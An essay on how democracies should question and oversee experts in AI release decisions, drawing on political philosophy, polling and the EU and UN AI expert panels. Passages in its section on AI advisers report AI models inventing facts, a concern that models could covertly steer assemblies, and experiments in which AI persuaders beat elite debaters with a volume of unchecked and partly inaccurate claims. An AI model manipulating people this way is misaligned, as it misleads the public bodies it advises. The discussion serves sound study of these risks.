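Moore thinks the search for the "real" expert leaves out much of what citizens can do. They can learn enough of a field's language to question its practitioners without being able to do the work themselves. Policy questions rarely have answers as clear as the time of an eclipse, and citizens sometimes know things that experts have missed. When experts at Britain's agriculture ministry assessed the effects of fallout from the Chernobyl disaster on sheep in Cumbria, they failed to recognise what the farmers there knew.

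Moore therefore asks how a democracy can organise the questioning of experts, and describes three models. In one, representative expertise, elected politicians supervise the experts. Voters only have to report problems, which they can do without knowing how to fix them. A parliamentary committee would question Dana and Erik on the voters' behalf. The committee's members are usually laypeople too, so Moore argues for giving parliaments, including the opposition, more research staff of their own.

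In participatory expertise, citizens question experts directly, for example in a group chosen by lot. This takes much more effort from the citizens who take part. Moore counts relevant-expertise aggregation as a radical version of this approach, because citizens could sometimes decide an issue in place of their representatives. A small group can also help people outside it, who may trust its judgement because its members resemble them and have studied the evidence.

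In associative expertise, people with a shared interest organise and find or develop their own expertise. AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge what counted as good science, and researchers listened partly because the activists threatened to stop cooperating with drug trials. In the release case, a patients' association could hire its own security researcher to check the developer's tests. But patients can't make a comparable threat, because the developer doesn't need their cooperation to train a model.

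The models can interfere with one another. Associations openly take sides, while organisers of citizen groups often exclude committed campaigners so that well-organised interests don't dominate. Associations can also undermine a policy that elected representatives have chosen, such as a vaccination programme. Challenging experts in public makes them justify their claims, but it can also hide a real consensus, and some companies and campaigners have manufactured doubt. AI developers could do the same by funding associations that look independent, making it harder for citizens to judge the experts' interests.

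Opening expert advice to the public also has drawbacks. If Dana knows that a lay audience is watching, she may choose the test that looks most thorough over the one she thinks will reveal most. Some of her judgement may also come from experience that she can't put into words, so requiring her to justify every step could make her advice worse.

### Whom does the American public trust on AI?

In US polls, more people trust independent experts to govern AI than trust technology companies or the government. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. The figures in Fathom's *AI Governance* are higher but in the same order, at 71% for independent experts, 61% for technology companies and 51% for federal agencies.

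The order is different when people are asked who should be in charge. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, people's top three choices to determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. Some people may think regulators should be in charge even though they doubt the present ones would do the job well.

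Gallup asked separately about writing the rules for AI and testing the systems. On the rules, 54% said the US government should make them, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. (People could evidently choose more than one answer.) More people, 72%, supported having independent experts run safety tests. Many Americans thus want experts to test AI systems without wanting them to have sole charge of the rules.

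People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do more. In a poll of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too little" (77% to 53%), but they are now also more sceptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests that Democrats' distrust probably reflects Republican control in Washington. If so, trust in a regulator may depend as much on which party is in power as on how well the regulator works.

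None of these polls tests whether people can recognise an independent expert. Two people who both want independent experts to run the tests might disagree about whether Erik, who owns shares in the developer, counts as independent.

### AI systems as advisers and persuaders

An assembly could also ask an AI system for advice. In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Petr Špecián (2024) argues that language models could in some respects serve democratic assemblies better than human experts do. Human experts are scarce and expensive, and many struggle to explain their work to outsiders. A model has no career to protect, is available at any hour, and can answer every member at once. It can rephrase a technical point until a member understands it, and it can combine material from computer science, economics and law, which few human experts could do.

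Špecián recognises that models sometimes invent facts and may defend them when challenged. He worries more about values, because any adviser has to choose what to emphasise or leave out, and a model's choices may not match the assembly's. He thinks debate and majority voting already give some protection against bad advice from humans and machines. He would add models trained specifically to advise, better training for representatives in questioning them, and hearings in which several models argue against one another.

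The model's developer might have a stake in the decision, as might the developer of the AI adviser that Ober and Tasioulas propose. Members would then have to notice if the model was steering them, which recent experiments suggest would be hard.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further still. Among people who had opposed the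 proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI models seem to have outperformed the debaters mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

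The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is also a problem for judging human experts by their arguments, because Dana or Erik could gain support just by making more claims. But the persuaders in these conversations had no rival to expose their errors, so a hearing with both experts present might go better.

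In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus, and an AI competed with professional fundraisers to get donations from it for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision. But an assembly that votes the same afternoon would do so while the effect is near its strongest.

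The experiments may overstate the danger of an AI adviser, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade people, and an honest adviser would have different instructions. The participants were also strangers who were paid to take part and typed alone, whereas assembly members can compare notes and may already know and trust some of the human experts. But a developer or lobbyist could give a model the same kind of instructions without telling the assembly.

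Some precautions follow fairly directly from the results. An assembly could limit the length of an AI adviser's answers, have people check its claims before members rely on them, and leave time between the last conversation and the vote. Nobody yet knows how long that gap should be, because the researchers measured opinions right after the conversations and not again for months. The experiments didn't test Špecián's proposal to have models argue against one another. Opposing models might expose each other's false claims, or they might give members twice as many claims to sort through.

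## Why should public authority have the last word?

If citizens often misjudge experts, it may seem better to let the experts decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that only people who know enough to use political power well should have it. His argument is hard to dismiss because it is based on the rights of people harmed by bad decisions and doesn't assume that experts deserve to rule.

### The competence argument

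In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) writes that nobody should have to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon or sail with an incompetent captain. He imagines three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. Another convicts because its members believe a conspiracy theory. The third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and the government has no right to enforce them.

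He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the decision-makers are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury can't defend a careless verdict by pointing to its good record. But decisions don't have to be correct to satisfy it. A careful jury may convict an innocent person without violating the principle. A doctor who picks a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be right.

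Governments also impose momentous decisions by force, and voters choose who governs. Because a vote gives each citizen a little power over everyone else as well as a say over her own life, Brennan concludes that voters, like jurors, should have to be competent. Democracies already accept something similar when they exclude children from voting and require judges to have law degrees. Brennan thinks restricting the vote would probably produce better results and would be less unjust than letting every adult vote, though perhaps still unjust.

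The argument applies easily to the release case. Officials who approve a model without understanding the test results risk the lives of patients who never agreed to it. The town bridge is an even clearer case. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, accepts that a democratic decision about the bridge would most likely be illegitimate, since the engineer can tell whether it would stand. But stability is all that matters in her example. In a real town, someone must first decide whether the town needs a bridge, can afford it and will accept the demolition of a few houses, and the engineer has no special knowledge of those questions.

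Brennan's principle is also a weaker argument for expert rule than it appears because, as a post on the blog Practical Ethics points out, it rules people out of authority without establishing who should have it. It can also disqualify experts. Security researchers who decided how many hospital closures were acceptable, without finding out how closures affect patients, would be making that part of the decision incompetently. The principle gives a regulator a strong reason to get expert advice and understand it, but that doesn't require handing over the decision.

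Critics also doubt that restricting the vote would satisfy the principle. According to *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, it can't guarantee a competent electoral decision. Someone who passes an examination in politics may still vote carelessly. The paper would place more responsibility on political parties, because voters can easily choose well enough if all the parties are sound. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that Brennan's remedy suffers from the same injustices he finds in democracy. Juries and electorates also differ in practice. A court can question twelve jurors and require them to hear the evidence, but a government that tested millions of voters would spend far more and would have a motive to write the test in its own favour.

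### What makes an expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that political decisions can be good or bad and that some people judge them better than others, but he denies that this gives the better judges a right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the mistake of assuming that expertise confers authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

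Brennan can agree with much of this. In a passage of his article quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says the fallacy is thinking that expertise is enough to justify power. His own principle only takes power away from the incompetent.

Estlund therefore adds a further argument, that authority requires a justification people can accept. Suppose one religion is true. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone else, including those who sincerely doubt it. Estlund thinks this doubt means they have no right to rule, even if their beliefs are true. The same would apply to a panel that knew how much AI risk a country should accept.

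Justifying a government can't require everyone's agreement, because then a single fanatic could veto any government. Estlund says the justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, and he disqualifies some, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. Some qualified views may still be false. For example, he thinks an atheist has a legitimate objection to laws justified only by Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

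In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) reports three criticisms of this requirement. First, it may not rule out every form of epistocracy. For instance, if all qualified points of view accepted that people who can't name the main parties vote badly, the requirement would not obviously protect those people's votes. Second, there may be no principled way to say which views are qualified. A regulator that could dismiss its opponents as unreasonable could claim that everybody who counts had accepted its policy. Third, critics question whether anyone has a consistent defence of the requirement, given that some apparently reasonable people reject it.

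Viehoff has a different argument that doesn't need the requirement. He thinks we sometimes have a duty to obey an expert, because obeying helps us do what we ought to do anyway. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack and a doctor on board can't reach him, you should follow the doctor's instructions. But you have this duty only if you can identify the doctor more reliably than you could work out the treatment yourself.

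Political authority is harder to justify in this way because laws settle what people must do once someone has weighed all the competing considerations, not just how to achieve a goal they already have. Settling that takes moral judgement as well as technical skill. You can test a shoemaker by wearing the shoes, even if you could never make a pair, but you can test a moral expert only by comparing her past judgements with your own considered views. People who disagree about morality will therefore trust different experts, and no single expert will have authority over most of the community.

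This still allows experts to have technical authority within a public decision. Viehoff mentions a case in which citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, and the best way to do so is to obey the government's chief scientist. Similarly, once parliament has told hospitals to protect themselves from AI-assisted attacks, the hospitals may have a duty to install the software updates that security experts order. The experts would still have no authority over whether to release the model. Viehoff's argument also allows voters to prefer competent candidates and the law to require qualifications for some offices.

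### Equal standing and good results

A more direct defence of public authority is that people who must live under the same decision should take part in it as equals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from this idea in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*. He holds that democratic discussion should discover people's interests and find just ways to advance them, but that it must do so fairly, giving everyone's views and interests a proper hearing. If only experts decided about the release, dialysis patients could reasonably complain that others had weighed their lives without asking them, even if the experts meant well.

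*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), drawing on Christiano's earlier work, points out that people have power only if they know which policies will promote their interests. The patients would therefore need access to the experts' reasons as well as an equal vote for the legislature that oversees the regulator.

Estlund argues that equal treatment can't fully justify democracy either. Flipping a coin between two policies treats everyone equally, because nobody has any influence, and it costs much less than an election, yet hardly anyone would accept government by coin flip. He infers that people want a procedure to take account of citizens' views partly because they expect those views to be better than random.

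Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial gives the jailer a duty not to free a convicted prisoner, and gives everyone else a duty not to punish someone the jury has acquitted, even when the verdict is wrong. Trials create these duties partly because evidence and cross-examination make them fairly good at finding the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for similar reasons, within limits. On his view, democracy must be more accurate than chance and the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept, but it need not be the most accurate procedure possible. He admits that it would lose this authority if most voters were selfish and uninformed.

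A theory that bases legitimacy only on good results faces what Peter calls the authority dilemma. Suppose a parliament makes the right decision about AI releases 80% of the time and an expert panel 90% of the time. If only accuracy matters, the panel should decide. Anyone who could calculate those percentages would also have to know the right decisions already, and could simply make them. Democracy is then either unnecessary or valuable for some reason other than accuracy. Peter thinks Estlund's theory has the same weakness, because someone must judge which procedure is the most accurate.

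Defenders reply that one can assess a procedure without knowing the right answer to every question. Almost everyone agrees that famine and economic collapse are bad, for example, so countries that avoid them must be making some decisions well. This reply is good for democracy in general but helps less with AI, because governments have made few decisions about whether to release AI systems, and nobody can tell how most of the alternatives would have turned out.

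Peter's own solution is to ask who has the authority to say what is true on a particular question. If an engineer does, she should decide. If nobody does, there is a presumption in favour of deciding democratically. On this view, there would still be a case for public control over acceptable risk even if Landemore were wrong that large, diverse groups judge better than experts.

### Dividing aims from means

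Christiano proposes that citizens define the aims society is to pursue, while legislators devise and carry out the means (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *values only voting*, 2017). Experts supply the knowledge this requires.

Christiano developed the idea partly in answer to the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that voters have little reason to study politics because one vote almost never changes a result and becoming well informed takes a lot of work. Christiano thinks people are less selfish than this suggests, but he agrees that they have limited time. Most have jobs and families, and they are entitled to some rest. He adds that Downs leaves out the parties, newspapers, universities and associations that carry information between specialists and everyone else.

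In the release case, citizens might choose, through their elected representatives, to keep hospitals running and to let people benefit from better software. The regulator and its advisers would then find the best way to achieve both aims. But these aims conflict, and ranking them still wouldn't settle how dangerous a model must be before the regulator holds it back.

Suppose parliament tries to be more precise by declaring that serious misuse is nine times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator must then hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of serious misuse. The experts still have to decide what "serious" means, and their definition can determine whether a model is released. For one model, they expect an 8% chance that attackers would close a hospital for between one and six days, and a 6% chance that they would close one for a week or more. If the experts count any closure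 as serious, the chance is 14% and the regulator must hold the model back. If they count only the longer closures, the chance is 6% and the regulator can approve the release.

Defenders of the division of labour can accept that aims and means are not always separate, and ask the experts to return choices that involve both to the public body. Parliament, or a regulator acting on its instructions, could then say how bad each kind of closure would be. The expected loss from release is the chance of each kind of closure times its loss, added up across the kinds. The table counts a needless delay as a loss of 1, so the expected loss from holding back is the chance that no serious misuse would have happened.

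| What the public body or the experts choose | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closure counts as 9 | 1.26 | 0.86 | Hold |
| Only long closures count, as 9 | 0.54 | 0.94 | Release |
| Short closures count as 2, long ones as 9 | 0.70 | 0.86 | Release |
| Short closures count as 5, long ones as 9 | 0.94 | 0.86 | Hold |

The experts' probabilities are the same in every row. In the last two rows, the public body has given each outcome its own value, so nobody has to decide whether a short closure is "serious". The decision depends openly on whether a short closure is twice or five times as bad as a needless delay.

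This answer removes only some of the experts' hidden power. They still choose which outcomes to list, and might leave out a closure that lasts only an hour but happens during an operation. The choice of means also affects the aims. Vetting users could protect hospitals but reduce people's privacy, an effect parliament may not have considered when it set the aims. People also often revise their aims after learning what is possible. The experts and the public body therefore have to consult each other more than once, and the public body needs staff with enough technical knowledge to notice a value judgement in a technical report.

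### Who sets the values inside an AI system?

The same argument arises over how an AI system should behave. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making a system follow certain rules from the normative problem of choosing them. An epistocratic approach relies on ethical theories or experts in ethics to choose the rules, while a democratic approach lets the people affected choose them.

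The method used to train a model doesn't settle who should choose its values. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can look democratic. But a company could take all the ratings from ethicists, or train a model on a list of principles written by the public.

Reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether moral questions have single correct answers, so a developer usually can't justify its choice by proving it right. Supporters of democratic control hope to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say. They argue partly that this would produce better results, for example because people know their own interests. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote can be more reliable than one person's judgement. But the theorem could also support a vote among ethicists, and it assumes there is a correct answer,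 which supporters of democratic control may doubt.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument about coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat restricts its user by imposing someone else's values. For the argument to favour democracy, its supporters must show that AI rules can coerce people, that such coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that an epistocratic approach couldn't avoid it. All four claims are open to challenge. The user isn't coerced if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Democratic procedures rest on values of their own, such as equality, which some people may reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too weak to regulate anything.

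They conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation while preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. Competition lets the user who wants to buy meat choose another assistant, but it doesn't protect a hospital patient from attackers who harm her with a model she has never used. The argument from coercion is therefore stronger for the release of dangerous models than for many rules about an assistant's everyday behaviour.

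In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask how to build public influence into AI development. They apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences, at two levels.

One level is the behaviour of a finished system. They write this as

*f*(*X*, *P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P*<sub>n</sub>) = *Y*,

where *f* is the system, *X* is a user's request, each *P* is one stakeholder's stated preferences, and *Y* is the answer. "Stakeholders" here means everyone affected, which can include the whole public. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils about university courses, while education authorities, parents and the universities all have preferences about its answers.

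Researchers can then test the system against standards for good voting rules. For example, a group should never get a worse answer because it stated its preferences, and the system shouldn't give an answer if everyone prefers another possible one. Since AI systems are unpredictable, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system breaks these standards. They don't think equal treatment is a sufficient standard, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally. A government that made decisions by coin flip would also treat everyone equally while ignoring their preferences.

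The other level is development, where they find that the public could take part in a series of decisions, such as whether to build a system for a particular use, what data to train it on, and whether to deploy it. They propose that stakeholders agree at the start on what to measure and what results would justify deployment. Someone may still have to decide later whether the system has met the standard.

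For numerical thresholds, they recommend methods based on the median, which limit the effect of extreme or tactical votes. Suppose five groups put the highest acceptable chance of serious misuse at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.6%. If the last group says 90% to get a laxer rule, the mean rises to 21.6%, but the median stays at 5%. Choosing the measurements and the thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, is still an unsolved problem.

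Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer as a stakeholder, because it ultimately decides what the system does. They don't propose any institutions or report any trials with the public. Someone could use their standards to show that a developer had ignored people's preferences, but only a law and a public authority able to enforce it could make the developer respond. They do warn that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to disregard public opinion, and they suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

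### Keeping advice subordinate

A law that gives a regulator the last word doesn't guarantee that the regulator will use it. Officials who are short of time may sign whatever the experts recommend. Several legal devices can help, but each can fail.

The regulator can begin by writing the question that the panel will answer. It can ask how likely attackers are to use a model to close a hospital for a week within a year of its release, rather than whether the model is safe. But officials can use a narrow question to avoid bad news, for example by asking only about hospitals when the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The panel should therefore be free to raise dangers nobody asked about, even though it could use that freedom to set its own agenda.

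If the panel publishes its reasons and dissents, outsiders can see how much support the regulator had for its decision. However, the panel can't publish instructions for an attack, so some of the most important evidence may have to stay secret. Members may also settle on vague wording to avoid embarrassing a colleague, and a developer can quote one weak dissent to make a near-consensus look like an even split.

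A rule that the regulator must either follow expert advice or explain publicly why it hasn't can fail in opposite ways. If a court or parliament accepts an explanation such as "we considered all the evidence", the regulator can reject the advice without giving a real reason. If rejecting the advice takes forty pages and exposes officials to blame, while accepting it takes one signature, officials will nearly always accept it, and the experts will in effect decide. Requiring reasons for following the advice as well as for rejecting it would reduce this imbalance.

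Deadlines stop a panel from blocking a release by never finishing its report. But in the hypothetical case, the developer holds the test results and could deliver them on day 25 of 30, leaving the panel five days to study them. A better rule would start the 30 days only when the regulator has everything it asked for.

A right of appeal lets a court check that the regulator obeyed the law and considered the expert panel's advice. But judges may understand AI even less than the regulator's officials do, and a decision that matches the panel's advice is easier to defend in court. A cautious regulator might therefore follow the advice just to avoid losing an appeal, which would give the experts more power.

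The public authority must also be able to dismiss experts who, for instance, hide shares in an AI developer. But if a minister can dismiss experts for an unwelcome estimate, their replacements will know what she wants to hear. Fixed terms and a short list of grounds for dismissal protect honest experts, but they also make it harder to remove careless ones.

None of these devices can force an authority to take good advice seriously. Mansbridge and colleagues, in the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, call it "decoupling" when good reasons from one part of a political system don't reach another. Their examples include US legislators who resisted scientific data on global warming. They also describe the opposite failure, in which institutions are so closely connected that they all make the same mistake and nobody corrects it. When experts are too attached to one idea of a disease, for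 example, patients' groups or journalists can sometimes show them what they have missed. A law that forced regulators to obey their advisers would prevent decoupling but make shared mistakes more likely.

A decision that rejects sound advice may still be binding, depending on how it was made. If the regulator studied the panel's warning, weighed it and approved the model anyway, its decision resembles a careful jury's mistaken verdict, which people should normally accept. If the officials never opened the report, they resemble the jury in Brennan's example that ignored the trial, and Estlund would also have little reason to defend their authority. A court could cancel their decision without judging whether the model was dangerous.

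## What do official expert bodies on AI do?

Several official bodies now give governments expert advice on AI. The EU's scientific panel helps the European Commission enforce the AI Act, and a UN panel assesses research for all UN member states. The International AI Safety Report also assesses research, but for a smaller group of governments, while the UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models itself. None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, so their influence depends on whether someone with legal power acts on what they report.

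### Who chooses the experts?

The EU and UN panels both started work in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the EU panel, and the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets those for the UN panel.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The European Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
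| Size and term | Up to 60 people for two years | 40 people for three years |
| Conflicts of interest | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations | Disclosure of interests |
| Agreement needed | A majority of members for a formal alert | "Broad consensus" on the first report |
| What the panel may say | Opinions, recommendations and alerts about particular models | Findings relevant to policy, but no policy prescriptions |
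| Who decides afterwards | The Commission, through its AI Office | Each government |

Nationality affects both selections. The EU panel must include at least one expert from each member state, if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, criticised this rule in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission chose the members. He wrote that national governments had pressed the Commission to accept quotas, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced AI. He wanted specialists who had tested companies' models as outsiders, because earlier EU groups of AI generalists had produced mixed results.

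The list on the European Commission's page has at least one expert from each of the 27 member states, although the exceptions in the rule would have let the Commission leave some countries out. It also has 11 experts from outside the European Economic Area, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The Commission describes the members as leading technical experts in fields such as testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much expertise the Commission gave up to meet the quotas without knowing whom it turned down. Experts from different countries may also bring different knowledge, though nationality is a poor guide to that if they all trained in the same few research groups.

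The fields the Commission lists are mostly technical, so the panel may know less about how a hospital copes with a cyberattack than about how the attack works. The panel can partly make up for this by holding hearings. If three members ask for one, the chair may have it organised, and the Commission must publish the conclusions.

The UN panel has a broader membership. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

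The US government objected to this panel. Its representative, Lovelace, criticized the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The panel has no such authority, because it can't set or enforce rules. The complaint about selection has more basis. The UN published its selection criteria, but the three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates also provide staff for the panel's secretariat, though the UN cannot review or change the panel's findings.

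### Ties to companies and to governments

Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban applies only during their term, so it doesn't exclude former employees. Erik, the invented expert who left a developer but kept his shares, would have to declare them publicly, and the Commission would then have to decide whether he was independent enough.

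The UN panel includes people from the private sector. Its members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests as candidates and throughout their term, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. The UN argues that disclosure and the rule that members serve in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. Disclosure lets colleagues take a member's interests into account, but it doesn't remove those interests. The EU's stricter rule has a drawback too, because it excludes everyone who currently works on the most advanced models at AI companies.

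In the EU, companies can make their case in an Advisory Forum, which also includes civil society and academics. In November its members elected one chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Keeping the forum separate from the expert panel makes it easier to tell an expert's estimate from a company's request, although researchers on the panel may still depend on companies for information.

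EU experts also have ties to the authority they advise. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission chooses which members work on each task. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, has also become Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These ties make officials more likely to hear the panel's advice, but they may also make members more reluctant to say publicly that the AI Office has made a mistake.

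### Summaries and new tests

The UN panel assesses existing research and must inform policy without prescribing it. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July. The panel found that AI systems were improving faster than the methods for managing their risks, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out tasks on their own) will follow their instructions. It also reported that the US had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

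These are factual findings, but the panel also comes close to a recommendation when it writes that realising AI's benefits safely requires investment and policies that encourage fair access and reward innovation. Ressa went further when the UN announced the report, saying the risks "are too high" (United Nations, 2026), which is a value judgement that the panel's research can't settle.

The International AI Safety Report also summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. According to DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, it began as an interim report, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, before an international summit in France. A second edition followed in February 2026. Participating governments nominate experts to advise on the report, but its chair and writers decide what goes into it.

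Bengio chairs both this report and the UN panel, and he is a member of the EU panel. One person can't control all three, but because he has a role in each and they draw on much of the same research, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models, sometimes before release, and can discover things that no published paper contains. But it has no power to stop a release, and it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer that expects bad results could refuse, and the institute has a reason to be tactful if it wants to keep its access.

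Few governments could check a developer's claims even this well. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and it described institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, suggests linking the UN panel with the international network of public AI institutes (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). This would give the panel better measurements to summarise, and countries without an institute could benefit from tests done elsewhere.

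### Where does the dissent go?

An expert body that publishes a single joint view may hide important disagreements. The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its first report represents "a broad consensus", with a note that no member is expected to endorse every point. The note is honest and lets 40 people publish together, but it doesn't show how many members doubted a particular finding.

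The EU regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's own rules of procedure and doesn't itself require the panel to record dissent. Those rules may include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time when 60 people agree, but it doesn't distinguish a member who strongly supports a text from one who never read it.

Voting can also discard information about how worried the experts are. Suppose 20 of the 60 members think there is a 50% chance that a model will cause serious harm, and the other 40 put the chance at 1%. If members vote for an alert only when their own estimate is above 10%, the alert fails by 40 votes to 20. A regulator would probably still want to know that the average estimate is about 17% and that a third of the panel is very worried.

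The EU rules give a minority of the panel some influence, since three members can ask for a hearing and a third of the panel can support a request for a developer's documents. The panel could also publish the range of its members' estimates with each opinion, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### From an alert to a recall

The EU panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office requested, so they would do this work unpaid.

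Besides warning of a concrete risk, an alert can argue that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, for example because its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission may then designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Designation gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

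The members may need information that only the developer has. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse but must give the panel its reasons. If it obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and two other members assigned to the task may see them. In a later vote on an alert, up to 57 members would be relying on what those three told them, so the size of the majority would be a poor measure of how strong the confidential evidence was.

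After a majority votes to send the alert, the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. But the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, so the AI Office can delay the deadline by asking for more information. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches any measures.

The regulation requires the AI Office to explain why it won't request documents for the panel, but not why it has closed an alert. A duty to give reasons would be more useful for closed alerts, because ignoring a well-founded alert could do far more harm than refusing a request for documents.

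If the AI Office decides to act, it can start by demanding information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, and it may appoint members of the panel to run the tests. The Commission can then request changes or a recall, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request.

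| Step | Who takes it | Expert finding or public decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why a model may be dangerous | Panel members | Expert finding |
| Vote to send an alert | The panel | Expert finding, plus a judgement that the danger deserves attention |
| Launch measures or close the alert | AI Office | Public decision |
| Demand documents | Commission | Public decision |
| Test the model | Commission, perhaps using panel members | Public decision to run the test; expert finding about the result |
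| Request changes, a restriction or a recall | Commission, with advice from three panel members | Public decision |
| Impose a fine | Commission | Public decision |

### Has the Commission used these powers?

The panel doesn't appear to have sent an alert yet. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention one. However, the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't specifically mention alerts, so the panel could have sent one that never became public, for example if the AI Office closed it.

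The Commission has used some of its powers without an alert. It gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In some requests, the Commission asked developers how they kept their models secure, used outside testers and monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

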